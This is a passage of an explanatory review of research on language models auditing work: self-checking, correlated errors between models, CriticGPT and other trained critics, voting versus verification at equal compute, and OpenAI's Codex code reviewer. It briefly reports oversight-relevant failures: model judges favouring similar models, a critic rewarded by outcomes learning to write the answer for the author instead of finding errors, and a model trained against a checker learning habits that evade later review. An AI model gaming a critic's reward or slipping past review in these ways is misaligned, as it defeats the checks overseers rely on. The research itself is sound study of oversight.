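Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models may also have gained so little because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers also compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which raised Qwen3's accuracy at solving problems by 35.4 points. After post-training, the models gained less from checking their own solutions and more from checking those of other model families.

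This explanation is plausible, but the phrases don't show how many errors the checks caught. The explanation also doesn't by itself account for why models accepted more of their own wrong answers after the training, though it could if the earlier checks removed the obvious mistakes and left those that are harder for the model to detect.

The comparison between families is also weakened by the fact that a strong model checking other families is often checking weaker models, which leave more errors to filter out. For example, the invented checker used earlier would raise accuracy by 19 points for a model that starts at 50%, but by less than 3 for one that starts at 95%.

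The false acceptance rates are better evidence because they don't depend directly on how many answers are wrong, though they do depend on how obvious the errors are. Similarity scores can also vary with how obvious the errors are. Two accurate models will often produce similar solutions because both are right, so a high score may partly indicate that the author is strong and its remaining errors are subtle.

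### Stronger authors and stronger critics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the strength of the model that wrote an answer from the strength of the model that checked it. They had 15 models solve and check problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To compare how often checkers caught different writer models' errors, they used only problems that every writer model had got wrong at least once.

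Errors by stronger models were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models share a developer, which might explain part of the drop, but almost every model that checked solutions showed the same pattern. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made visible slips, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the rest of the solution looked sound.

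Strong models may seem poor at auditing their own work partly because any strong model's work is hard to check. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Song separated this difficulty from poor self-audit by giving the same natural errors to the model that made them and to equally good critics.

Stronger checkers usually did better, but how much better depended on the problem. Zhou and colleagues scored each checker by averaging the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so random guessing would score 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, the score rose steadily with the checker's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65%.

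The reason seems to be that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When they wrongly rejected a right answer to a hard problem, 39.1% of their explanations contained a mistake in their own solution. A stronger critic helps most when it can solve problems that the author gets wrong, and much less when the problem is too hard for both. In this study, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the checker added little benefit when the author was strong. Current models can solve much harder problems, so these limits will now appear on harder problems than they did in the study.

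### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

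Choosing a model from another company helped only slightly. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and accurate models tended to share their errors even when from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity, and finds that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

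These figures probably exaggerate how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who learned the subject separately would agree more often than random guessers. Some of the supposed errors also come from mistakes in the tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these questions they all chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes agreement of this kind to a flaw in the test.

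A checker misses more errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the author. In an invented example, a checker answers each question itself and accepts the author's answer if the two match. Suppose the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the author got wrong. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker accepts 30% of the author's wrong answers. If they do so only a third of the time, it accepts about 17%.

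Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A critic that examines the author's reasoning could do better than one that only compares final answers, so the size of this bias doesn't carry over directly to other kinds of review.

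### When a model agrees with itself

People who ask a model to audit its own work may trust the work more if the model's later judgement agrees with it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this agreement with ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answered the new version. Models sometimes got the original question right, rewrote it successfully and then failed to choose "none of the above".

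The researchers scored consistency so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement. They then compared the scores with how often each model repeated physician-confirmed mistakes about medical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

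The link between consistency and mistakes appeared only across models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not significantly more prone to mistakes. The evidence is therefore a comparison of ten models that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

A tendency to say yes could also produce this link, because a model that approves almost everything will usually approve its own work and so look consistent. The link became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Some of the medical mistakes were similar, such as broadly sound advice that omitted a warning about when to seek urgent care. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from leniency. Even so, their results are a good reason not to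 choose a model as its own auditor just because its judgements match its work.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The experiments so far used general-purpose models as critics. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained one specially. They began with code written by ChatGPT and proceeded as follows:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each had caught the bug, whether it had invented any problems and how useful it was overall.
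3. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings.
4. They used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model would rate highly.

Critics trained without the injected bugs did much worse in automated tests.

The researchers also added a search that ran whenever CriticGPT was used. The search had CriticGPT repeatedly quote a passage and comment on it, building up 28 candidate critiques. It then chose the critique with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage quoted. The researchers could change the bonus to adjust the balance between bugs caught and false alarms.

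CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the injected bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. On code with natural errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human critiques 63% of the time. Extrapolating from smaller models, the researchers estimated that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power for pretraining to miss as few injected bugs as CriticGPT.

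CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models it was compared with started from the same saved weights, so its advantage as a critic can't come from different pretraining. This is good evidence that training for criticism can help a great deal even when the author and the critic started from the same weights. The benefit was less clear on natural errors, where CriticGPT without the search was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT because it had become more cautious.

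CriticGPT still invented many more problems than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT produced by itself.

The critic also found faults outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated "flawless", and showed people the cases where it reported a problem. In 24% of these, the critique led them to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second rater gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only examples that the critic had flagged, and reading a criticism may make people harsher.

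The tests used short pieces of code, so they don't show how CriticGPT would handle a bug spread across several files. The researchers also didn't test whether training ChatGPT on the improved reviews would make it write better code.

### Trained critics since CriticGPT

With training, a small critic can outperform a much larger model. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes a critic with 9 billion parameters that predicts whether proposed changes to a machine-learning system will work. Training it on about 11,000 critiques written by Gemini, and then on the results of running 15,500 proposals, raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 66.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.3% without training for this task. The comparison covers only this one narrow task.

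A model can also learn to be less lenient towards its own work. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), one model alternates between solving a mathematics problem and criticising its steps. After learning from examples, it accepted 98.8% of its right answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers and the required format raised the share of wrong answers it caught to 21.2%. When the researchers also rewarded accurate criticism, that share reached 42.6%, so the model still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

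Training a critic to find more faults may encourage it to invent them. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used an extra model in DeepSeekMath-V2 to check critiques for invented flaws. When they included its verdict in the critic's reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. The same checker measured this improvement, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

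Other researchers reward a critic according to how well another model does after receiving its advice. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a critic with 4 billion parameters raised the success rate of a model of the same size by 25.3 points on questions that combine several facts. It also helped larger models that weren't involved in its training. But on tasks that can be solved in one pass, such a critic can learn to write the whole solution for the other model to copy. In that case, a better final answer shows that the two models work well together, but not that the critic found any errors.

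*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter reward, which the critic receives only if it identifies a real weakness, the author model follows its advice, and that aspect improves. The researchers keep retraining the critic as the author model changes, because advice that helped an earlier version may be of little use to a better one.

Training the author model to use criticism can also help. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model for making useful changes to its answers after receiving criticism. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after criticism from 38.2% to 51.5% on three scientific benchmarks. The best of the other training methods reached 41.7%. This fits the finding in *Feedback Friction* that models often fail to act on good feedback, so a better critic alone may not be enough.

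## Comparisons of audits and extra attempts at equal cost

An audit makes a model write more text, and writing more can raise accuracy whatever the text is about. Even an audit that helps may be a poor use of computing power if further attempts at the same task would have helped more. To find out which helps more, researchers have to give audits and further attempts the same computing budget.

### Voting, choosing and revising

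The simplest use for extra attempts is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a program returns the most common final answer. The program only needs to tell whether two answers are the same, so nobody has to judge them.

Best-of-N selection instead keeps whichever of N answers a checker scores highest. Suppose nine of ten attempts at a problem give 12 and one gives 15. A vote returns 12 even if 15 is right. A good checker could choose 15 in that case, but a poor one could choose 15 when 12 is right. Neither method can return an answer that none of the attempts gave.

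A loop that generates, checks and revises, such as Self-Refine, can, because the model writes new answers as it goes.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put voting and best-of-N on one scale. For a given model, the amount of computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it writes. If a model writes S answers and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as an answer, the cost in units of one answer is

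S(1 + λV)

Four answers with two half-length checks each take as much output as eight answers (4 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 8), so the fair comparison is a vote among eight answers. The formula favours checking because it leaves out input tokens, and a call that compares answers has to include the problem and the evidence for each candidate in its prompt (*BOSS*, 2026).

### The cost of one more right answer

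In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 70% right. Auditing an answer takes half as much compute as generating one, and auditing all of them raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The audits therefore use the compute of 500 generations to get 25 more right answers, or 20 generations for each additional right answer.

A three-way vote needs two more attempts per question, or 2,000 generations. If there are only two possible answers and the attempts are independent, the vote is right when all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

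0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Accuracy rises to 78.4%, which is 84 more right answers at about 24 generations each. The next step up for each method costs more:

| Step | Extra generations | Extra right answers | Generations per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 500 | 25 | 20 |
| Second audit | 500 | 19 | 27 |
| From one attempt to a three-way vote | 2,000 | 84 | 24 |
| From a three-way to a five-way vote | 2,000 | 53 | 38 |

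(The second audit assumes the same repair and damage rates as the first, 20% and 5%.)

On these figures, someone with little compute should audit once. Voting between two attempts wouldn't help, because they can only agree or tie. Someone with enough compute for 2,000 generations should vote, because at those repair and damage rates accuracy would reach only about 77% after four audits and would never exceed 80%, however many more were run.

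### Why independence flatters the vote

The calculation gives every question the same 70% chance of a right answer, but real questions vary in difficulty. If the model gets the same 700 questions right every time and the same 300 wrong, the vote uses 2,000 generations without improving accuracy.

Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose the model always gets 500 questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the other 500, which still averages 70%. A three-way vote is right on only 35.2% of the harder questions, because voting favours the more likely answer, which is wrong on those questions. Total accuracy falls to 67.6%. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports a real case in which a three-way vote roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on common-sense questions and 2.5 on graduate-level science questions. The paper attributes the drop to noise from having so few votes, which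 may be the whole explanation.

A common way to express the problem is as an effective number of votes,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the attempts' errors. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among three trading signals from language models. The three were worth 1.03 votes, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independence would have predicted 64.9%.

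Nitarach also estimated the correlation on olympiad-level mathematics problems, but the estimates don't show how often attempts share errors. They were all negative, which would mean that shared errors don't handicap voting. However, the method calculates each problem's success rate from the same few attempts whose correlation it estimates, so the result for N attempts is always −1/(N − 1), whatever the attempts were. For eight attempts that is −0.143, one of the values in the paper.

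The assumption of two possible answers understates the vote's accuracy. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ from one another, and then the right answer can win without a majority. If no two wrong answers in the example ever matched, and a program broke ties at random, a three-way vote would be right 84.7% of the time.

Results from actual votes show how these errors balance out. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that happened to start at 70.1% on school mathematics. Voting raised its score to 76.3% with about the compute of four attempts, and to 80.9% with 16. Each extra right answer took about 48 generations at first and 139 over the whole range, so the invented example understated the generations voting needs by at least half. It also overstated the benefit of auditing. After three rounds of Self-Refine, the model scored 72.0%,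 the same as with a single careful attempt, while voting with the same compute scored 78.3%.

### When checking overtakes voting

Singhi and colleagues compared voting with best-of-N selection across a wide range of compute budgets, using the same underlying model to write and check answers. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on checks that GPT-4o had written with access to the correct solution. The model then wrote up to 256 answers to each of 128 competition mathematics problems and checked each answer up to 32 times.

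With equal numbers of answers, checking looked far better. It matched voting with a quarter as many. But the researchers allowed a check to be twice as long as an answer, so an answer with 32 checks cost 65 times as much as an answer alone. Once they counted this, voting won at small budgets and checking won only at large ones:

| Model | Test | Compute to match voting | Gain over the best vote | Compute for that gain |
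|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check | Competition mathematics | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to check | Competition mathematics | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no extra training | Competition mathematics | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

The multiples are rough, because a gain of 3.8% on 128 problems is at most about five problems. The order is more reliable, since it was the same for every model.

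Checking overtakes voting because extra votes eventually stop helping. Llama's accuracy levelled off at around 128 answers, when the most common answer was clear and further attempts only confirmed it. After that point, compute is better used on checks than on more votes, even if each check takes a lot of it. Better checkers overtake voting sooner, and an untrained model needed up to 16 times as much compute as a trained one for the same result.

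Singhi and colleagues found that when there is enough compute to both write and check answers, the best number of answers grows faster with the budget than the best number of checks per answer. Their fitted curves imply that with ten times the compute, a user should write about 3.7 times as many answers and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where it solved up to 30% more than voting did. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) offers a reason. When most attempts were right, voting chose the correct answer more than 99% of the time. A trained checker could hardly improve on that, and on school mathematics the checker did worse, at 92.7%. When right answers were in the minority, voting did no better than picking at random, and a checker was most valuable. Users don't know in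 advance which kind of question they have, although wide disagreement among the attempts is a clue.

### Two hundred answers with fifty checks each

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested a very large amount of compute. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer 50 times. In every check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and then looked for errors. If the three best answers scored within 5% of each other and disagreed, the model compared each pair 100 times.

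The number of right answers was:

| | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote among 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 answers, checked by the same model | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| 200 answers, checked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

One AIME problem shows how the checks could beat the vote. Of the 200 answers, 124 gave the wrong result of 1 and only one gave the correct result of 601, so voting could not have found it. The checks gave the correct answer a score of 98% and the common wrong answer 36%.

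Each check took about 13,000 tokens, so checking 200 answers 50 times each took 130 million tokens, or about $650 per question at the public price. A vote among 200 answers costs a tiny fraction of that. However, Zhao and colleagues report that on AIME a vote among 10,000 answers was no more accurate than one among 50, so spending the $650 on a larger vote would have been a waste.

Dropping weak answers after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200, and giving the checks to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reduced it to $12. A vote among 500 answers costs about the same, so the last row of the table is the closest to an equal-cost comparison. Compared with a vote among 1,000 answers, the cheap checks scored clearly higher on AIME and the reasoning puzzles, but one question lower on LiveBench Math and four lower on MATH. These scores come from single runs, and AIME had only 15 questions,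 but the pattern agrees with Singhi's finding that checks were worth their price on the harder problems.

Writing more answers also made the checks more accurate, although it gave the checker more wrong answers to reject. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model argues some right answers better than others, so with more attempts, at least one right answer is likely to be clear enough to pass.

### Counting and judging the same answers

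Few people check an answer 50 times. Mirzaei tested the less compute-intensive audits that people actually use, on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He counted every token generated with each method, including critiques and reflections, and compared the method's accuracy with that of a vote using the same number of tokens. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, each on 150 mathematics questions. In all 18 comparisons where the model criticised, rewrote or chose among its own answers, it scored lower than the vote, reliably so in ten. Only two of those ten results remain reliable after a stricter correction for the number of tests, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result.

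The cleanest test used the same eight answers twice. The model picked the best of the eight, and a program separately counted the most common answer:

| Model | School mathematics: model's pick | School mathematics: vote | Competition mathematics: model's pick | Competition mathematics: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
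| 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The deficit nearly disappeared at 7 billion parameters because the larger model agreed with the majority more often, not because it judged better than the vote. In the rare cases where the two disagreed and one was right, the model was right only 20% to 33% of the time. Rewriting still lagged at that size, with Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion with compulsory retries scoring 3.6 to 10.1 points below a vote of equal cost.

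Reflexion normally retries only when the model marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers right, so Reflexion never retried, which made it look economical. Anyone who uses an audit that runs only when the model marks its answer wrong should therefore record how often it runs.

These are small models by current standards, and they had no training as checkers. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also used small models to answer questions, but varied the checker. Each of three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, answered every mathematics question four times. When the four answers disagreed, a checker examined them without seeing how many votes each had. When the models checked their own answers, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with a vote among the four answers. When gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger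 reasoning model, checked them using the same prompt, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with the vote.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the reversal with a calculation. On school mathematics, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7%. A checker's approval justifies overturning a three-to-one vote only if the checker approves right answers at least 32 times as often as wrong ones. The models that wrote the answers approved their own right answers only 1.6 times as often as their wrong ones, while for gpt-oss-120b the ratio was 47.5. A self-audit can therefore be somewhat informative but still much too weak to justify overturning a vote.

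The strong checker did even better when it could reason freely instead of filling in a structured form. It then gained 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points on the three tests while adding 21%, 49% and 69% to the token count. In the invented example's terms, each extra right answer took about 15 to 22 generations, compared with about 70 to 170 when moving from three votes to four. Much of the saving came from calling the checker only when the attempts disagreed, though this lets through any error that all four attempts share. On the hardest test, 46% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

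Agrawal and colleagues did not run an eight-way vote, which would have been a direct comparison at equal cost, though the small benefit of the fourth vote suggests that four more wouldn't have closed the gap. They also didn't ask gpt-oss-120b to answer the original questions itself. If it would have been right more often that way than when choosing among a weak model's answers, spending the money on its answers would have been better than spending it on votes or checks.

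A vote can also filter answers by withholding those on which the attempts disagree. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared such a vote with a checker that breaks a solution into steps and either certifies or declines it. On graduate-level science questions, the checker wrote about as many tokens as eight attempts. It certified 35% of the attempts, and 87.6% of those were right. An eight-way vote that kept 35 of 100 questions was right on 82.9% of them. The difference of 4.8 points could easily be chance (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5). If the tokens that the checker read are also counted, the vote could have used 19 attempts instead of eight.

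### Loops at olympiad level

The most striking success for revision comes from Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their procedure for writing olympiad proofs uses one model throughout:

1. The model writes a proof, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves the proof.
3. In the role of verifier, it goes through each step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
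4. Optionally, it reviews that list and deletes false alarms.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.

The procedure accepts a proof only after it passes five checks, and rejects one that repeatedly shows serious problems. With any of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models wrote 32 proofs and chose the best one, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively.

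It is unclear how much of this is due to the checks, because the two budgets differ by an unknown amount. A proof that passes at once needs only seven model calls, far fewer than 32, but Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem and don't give the number. They also describe a benefit that has little to do with finding errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and its first drafts nearly always used them all. The review in step 2 gave it up to 32,768 more to continue the same proof, while each of 32 separate attempts would have run into the limit.

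In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared repeated revision with extra attempts at equal token budgets, using 456 hard programming competition problems. They trained a model with 36 billion parameters to judge solutions, using about 160,000 examples marked right or wrong by tests, and then trained it on the whole loop of writing, checking and revising. A single attempt took about 60,000 tokens and solved 34% of the problems. At 160,000 tokens, revising one solution repeatedly solved about 49%, while writing several solutions and choosing one by the model's own checks solved about 45%. Revision stayed ahead at every budget tested, up to its limit of about 55% at 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such loops in parallel raised the score to 61% but used 7.6 million tokens per problem.

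This contradicts Mirzaei's results less directly than it seems to. Zhang's team compared revising with choosing, and both methods relied on the model's checks. The comparison didn't include voting, because two correct programs can look entirely different. Unlike Mirzaei's model, theirs had also been trained extensively for this work. Training probably matters a lot, since *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that existing reasoning models do better with separate attempts than with successive ones, in both mathematics and coding. Its best-supported explanation is that successive attempts explore fewer different solutions.

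Revision also takes less compute if it stops at the right time. In *SVR* (2026), giving every question more rounds did not consistently raise accuracy, but using the model's own verdict to choose when to stop helped. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose when to stop. On most of its benchmarks, it was at least as accurate as a 20-way vote with between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. Part of that reduction may come from comparing it with so large a vote, because the last several of 20 votes often change nothing and a smaller vote might have done as well. On one hard competition, though, *CoRefine* scored 11.7 points higher than the vote with nearly the same number of tokens.

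### Delay, false alarms and damaged answers

Token counts don't measure how long a method takes. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so with enough hardware a 16-way vote takes little longer than one attempt. A check has to wait for the draft, and a revision has to wait for the check. Zhang and colleagues therefore see saving time as the main benefit of parallel attempts, even though those attempts used tokens less efficiently.

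The advantage of extra attempts disappears when the hardware is fixed. In a mathematics contest that allowed five hours on one processor, Nitarach gave gpt-oss-20b eight attempts per problem and scored an average of 31 out of 50 over three runs. With 32 attempts, each had less time to finish, and the score was 26.

People have to spend time clearing false alarms. The hypothetical checker that rejects 10% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones would reject 250 of the 1,000 answers in the example, and 70 of those would be right. At five minutes each, a person would need nearly six hours to clear these false alarms. A checker that declines to answer can instead leave right answers uncertified. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, about 169 of 300 first answers were right, but the checker certified only 92 right answers. The checker's judgement was only part of the reason, since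 112 of the 300 attempts ended in an error, nearly always because the system had stalled.

Audits and votes can both turn right answers wrong. In the invented example, the audit repairs 60 answers and damages 35. Compared with the first attempt alone, the three-way vote repairs 147 and damages 63. The net gain doesn't show how many answers were damaged, which matters if someone has already acted on the first answer or if a new error is harder to notice than an old one.

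### Work that cannot be voted on

Two good essays almost never match, and neither do two correct changes to a large program, so a vote can rarely choose among several attempts at either. Short programs can be compared by what they do. AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, ran its candidate programs on generated inputs and grouped those that behaved alike, which is close to a vote. For a change spread over many files, someone or something usually has to judge the attempts.

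The gain from extra attempts then depends on how well the judge chooses among them. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model wrote eight patches for each of a set of real software problems. Using a checker trained to predict test results to choose among the patches raised the share of problems solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two other trained checkers, choosing among the same patches, reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), choosing from 32 patches raised the share solved by 4.5 to 7.9 points, but it remained far below the share of problems for which at least one patch worked.

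The form of the judgement matters too. *V1* (2026) has a model compare its solutions in pairs instead of scoring them one by one. On hard programming problems, this raised accuracy from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%. Zhao and colleagues also found pairwise comparison useful, because at least one answer must be wrong where two diverge, so the model can look for errors there.

Mirzaei suggests that for essays and other prose, the realistic alternative to self-criticism is picking a draft arbitrarily, and that self-criticism may well do better. This would fit the large gains that Madaan and colleagues reported for Self-Refine on open-ended writing. Their comparison of refined outputs with four separate first drafts was not quite equal, though, because four drafts take four calls to the model and Self-Refine can take nine.

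## Code review in use, surveys and case reports

Some software companies now use language models to review nearly all of their code. These companies' records cover real bugs, unclear requests and busy developers, which most experiments leave out. But a company rarely knows how many errors its model reviewer missed, and most of the published figures come from companies that sell these reviewers.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

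Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both writes and reviews code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the writer and the reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks". When Codex reviews a pull request it wrote, the model is therefore auditing its own work, although OpenAI has also trained it specially to review.

The reviewer can search the whole project and run its code. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw little more than the changed lines. Training for code review improved the results further. The team drew on earlier research such as CriticGPT but considered that research unsuitable for everyday use.

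The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is "similarly effective" on both, but acknowledge having no clean way to measure this.

The seven-point gap could arise because the model is slightly worse at reviewing its own code, but there are other explanations. People may abandon a request more readily when it took little effort to produce, and then they have no reason to fix it. Codex and human developers probably also work on different kinds of tasks. The post doesn't give the number of comments behind the percentages, or the share of human-written requests that received a comment, so the 36% can't show whether the reviewer is more lenient towards Codex.

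A code change is also an imperfect sign that a comment was right. An author may accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument, or put off fixing a real bug. Sometimes no person makes the decision. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes how an agent on Anthropic's Claude Code team often acts on a reviewer's findings before the code's author gets back. Developers at OpenAI also often use Codex to make the changes. A high rate of changes could therefore partly reflect a model accepting its own comments.

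Even if every change fixed a real bug, the rate would not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post the findings that maximise

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

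In an invented case, a real finding saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 10 more. If the chance that the comment is right is p, posting it saves on average

60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

minutes. This is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%, so a reviewer could be wrong three times out of four and still save time. The threshold depends heavily on how much a real finding saves:

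| Time saved by a real finding | Chance of being right needed to justify posting |
|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 2.5% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 2 minutes | Never worth posting |

A correct comment can still be bad, for the reason given in the last row. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in the comments of someone's personal research notebook.

Checking can take much longer than five minutes. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz recalls several comments on her own code that she at first thought were wrong, and says it took an hour of studying them closely to see that Codex was right. If checking took 60 minutes in the invented case, even a comment that was certain to be right would only break even. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written, so any precision figure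 that depends on such judgements is uncertain.

The rule also treats each comment separately, but a run of false alarms may lead developers to ignore the next real finding. Each false alarm can therefore do more harm than wasting a few minutes of their time.

OpenAI uses a different kind of checker when it trains models to write code. No developer has to read the results, so false alarms matter much less and the checker can be more sensitive. It can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code wouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker for training and code review, because a model trained to satisfy it could learn habits that make later review less effective.

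### Fewer tokens for the review

OpenAI also tested how well the reviewer works when it can write fewer tokens. The researchers took problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier model had reported and people had confirmed, then counted how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different token budgets.

The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens Codex had used to write the code. Extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. Recall was higher on human-written code at every token budget, and it fell faster on Codex-written code as the budget shrank.

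One possible reason is that a model's own errors look right to it at first, so it has to work through the code to find them. That would fit the experiments in which models corrected inserted mistakes far more often than their own. But the two sets contained different bugs, and those in Codex's code may have been harder for any reviewer to find. To test this, an equally good reviewer from another company would have to examine both sets with the same budgets.

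A test based on known problems is also incomplete. Suppose some code contains 100 serious bugs, and the earlier reviewer found 40. A new reviewer finds 36 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. Its recall is 90% on the known bugs but 48% on all 100. The 12 bugs that only the new reviewer found don't count toward its score, and might look like false alarms until someone checks them. Fagan's company records had the same weakness, but here the list also came from a model, so if the old and new reviewers miss the same kinds of bugs, those bugs are missing from the test.

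Trębacz and colleagues report that by October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. They also report fewer merged requests that later need a bug fix, but give no figures. They worry most that teams will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

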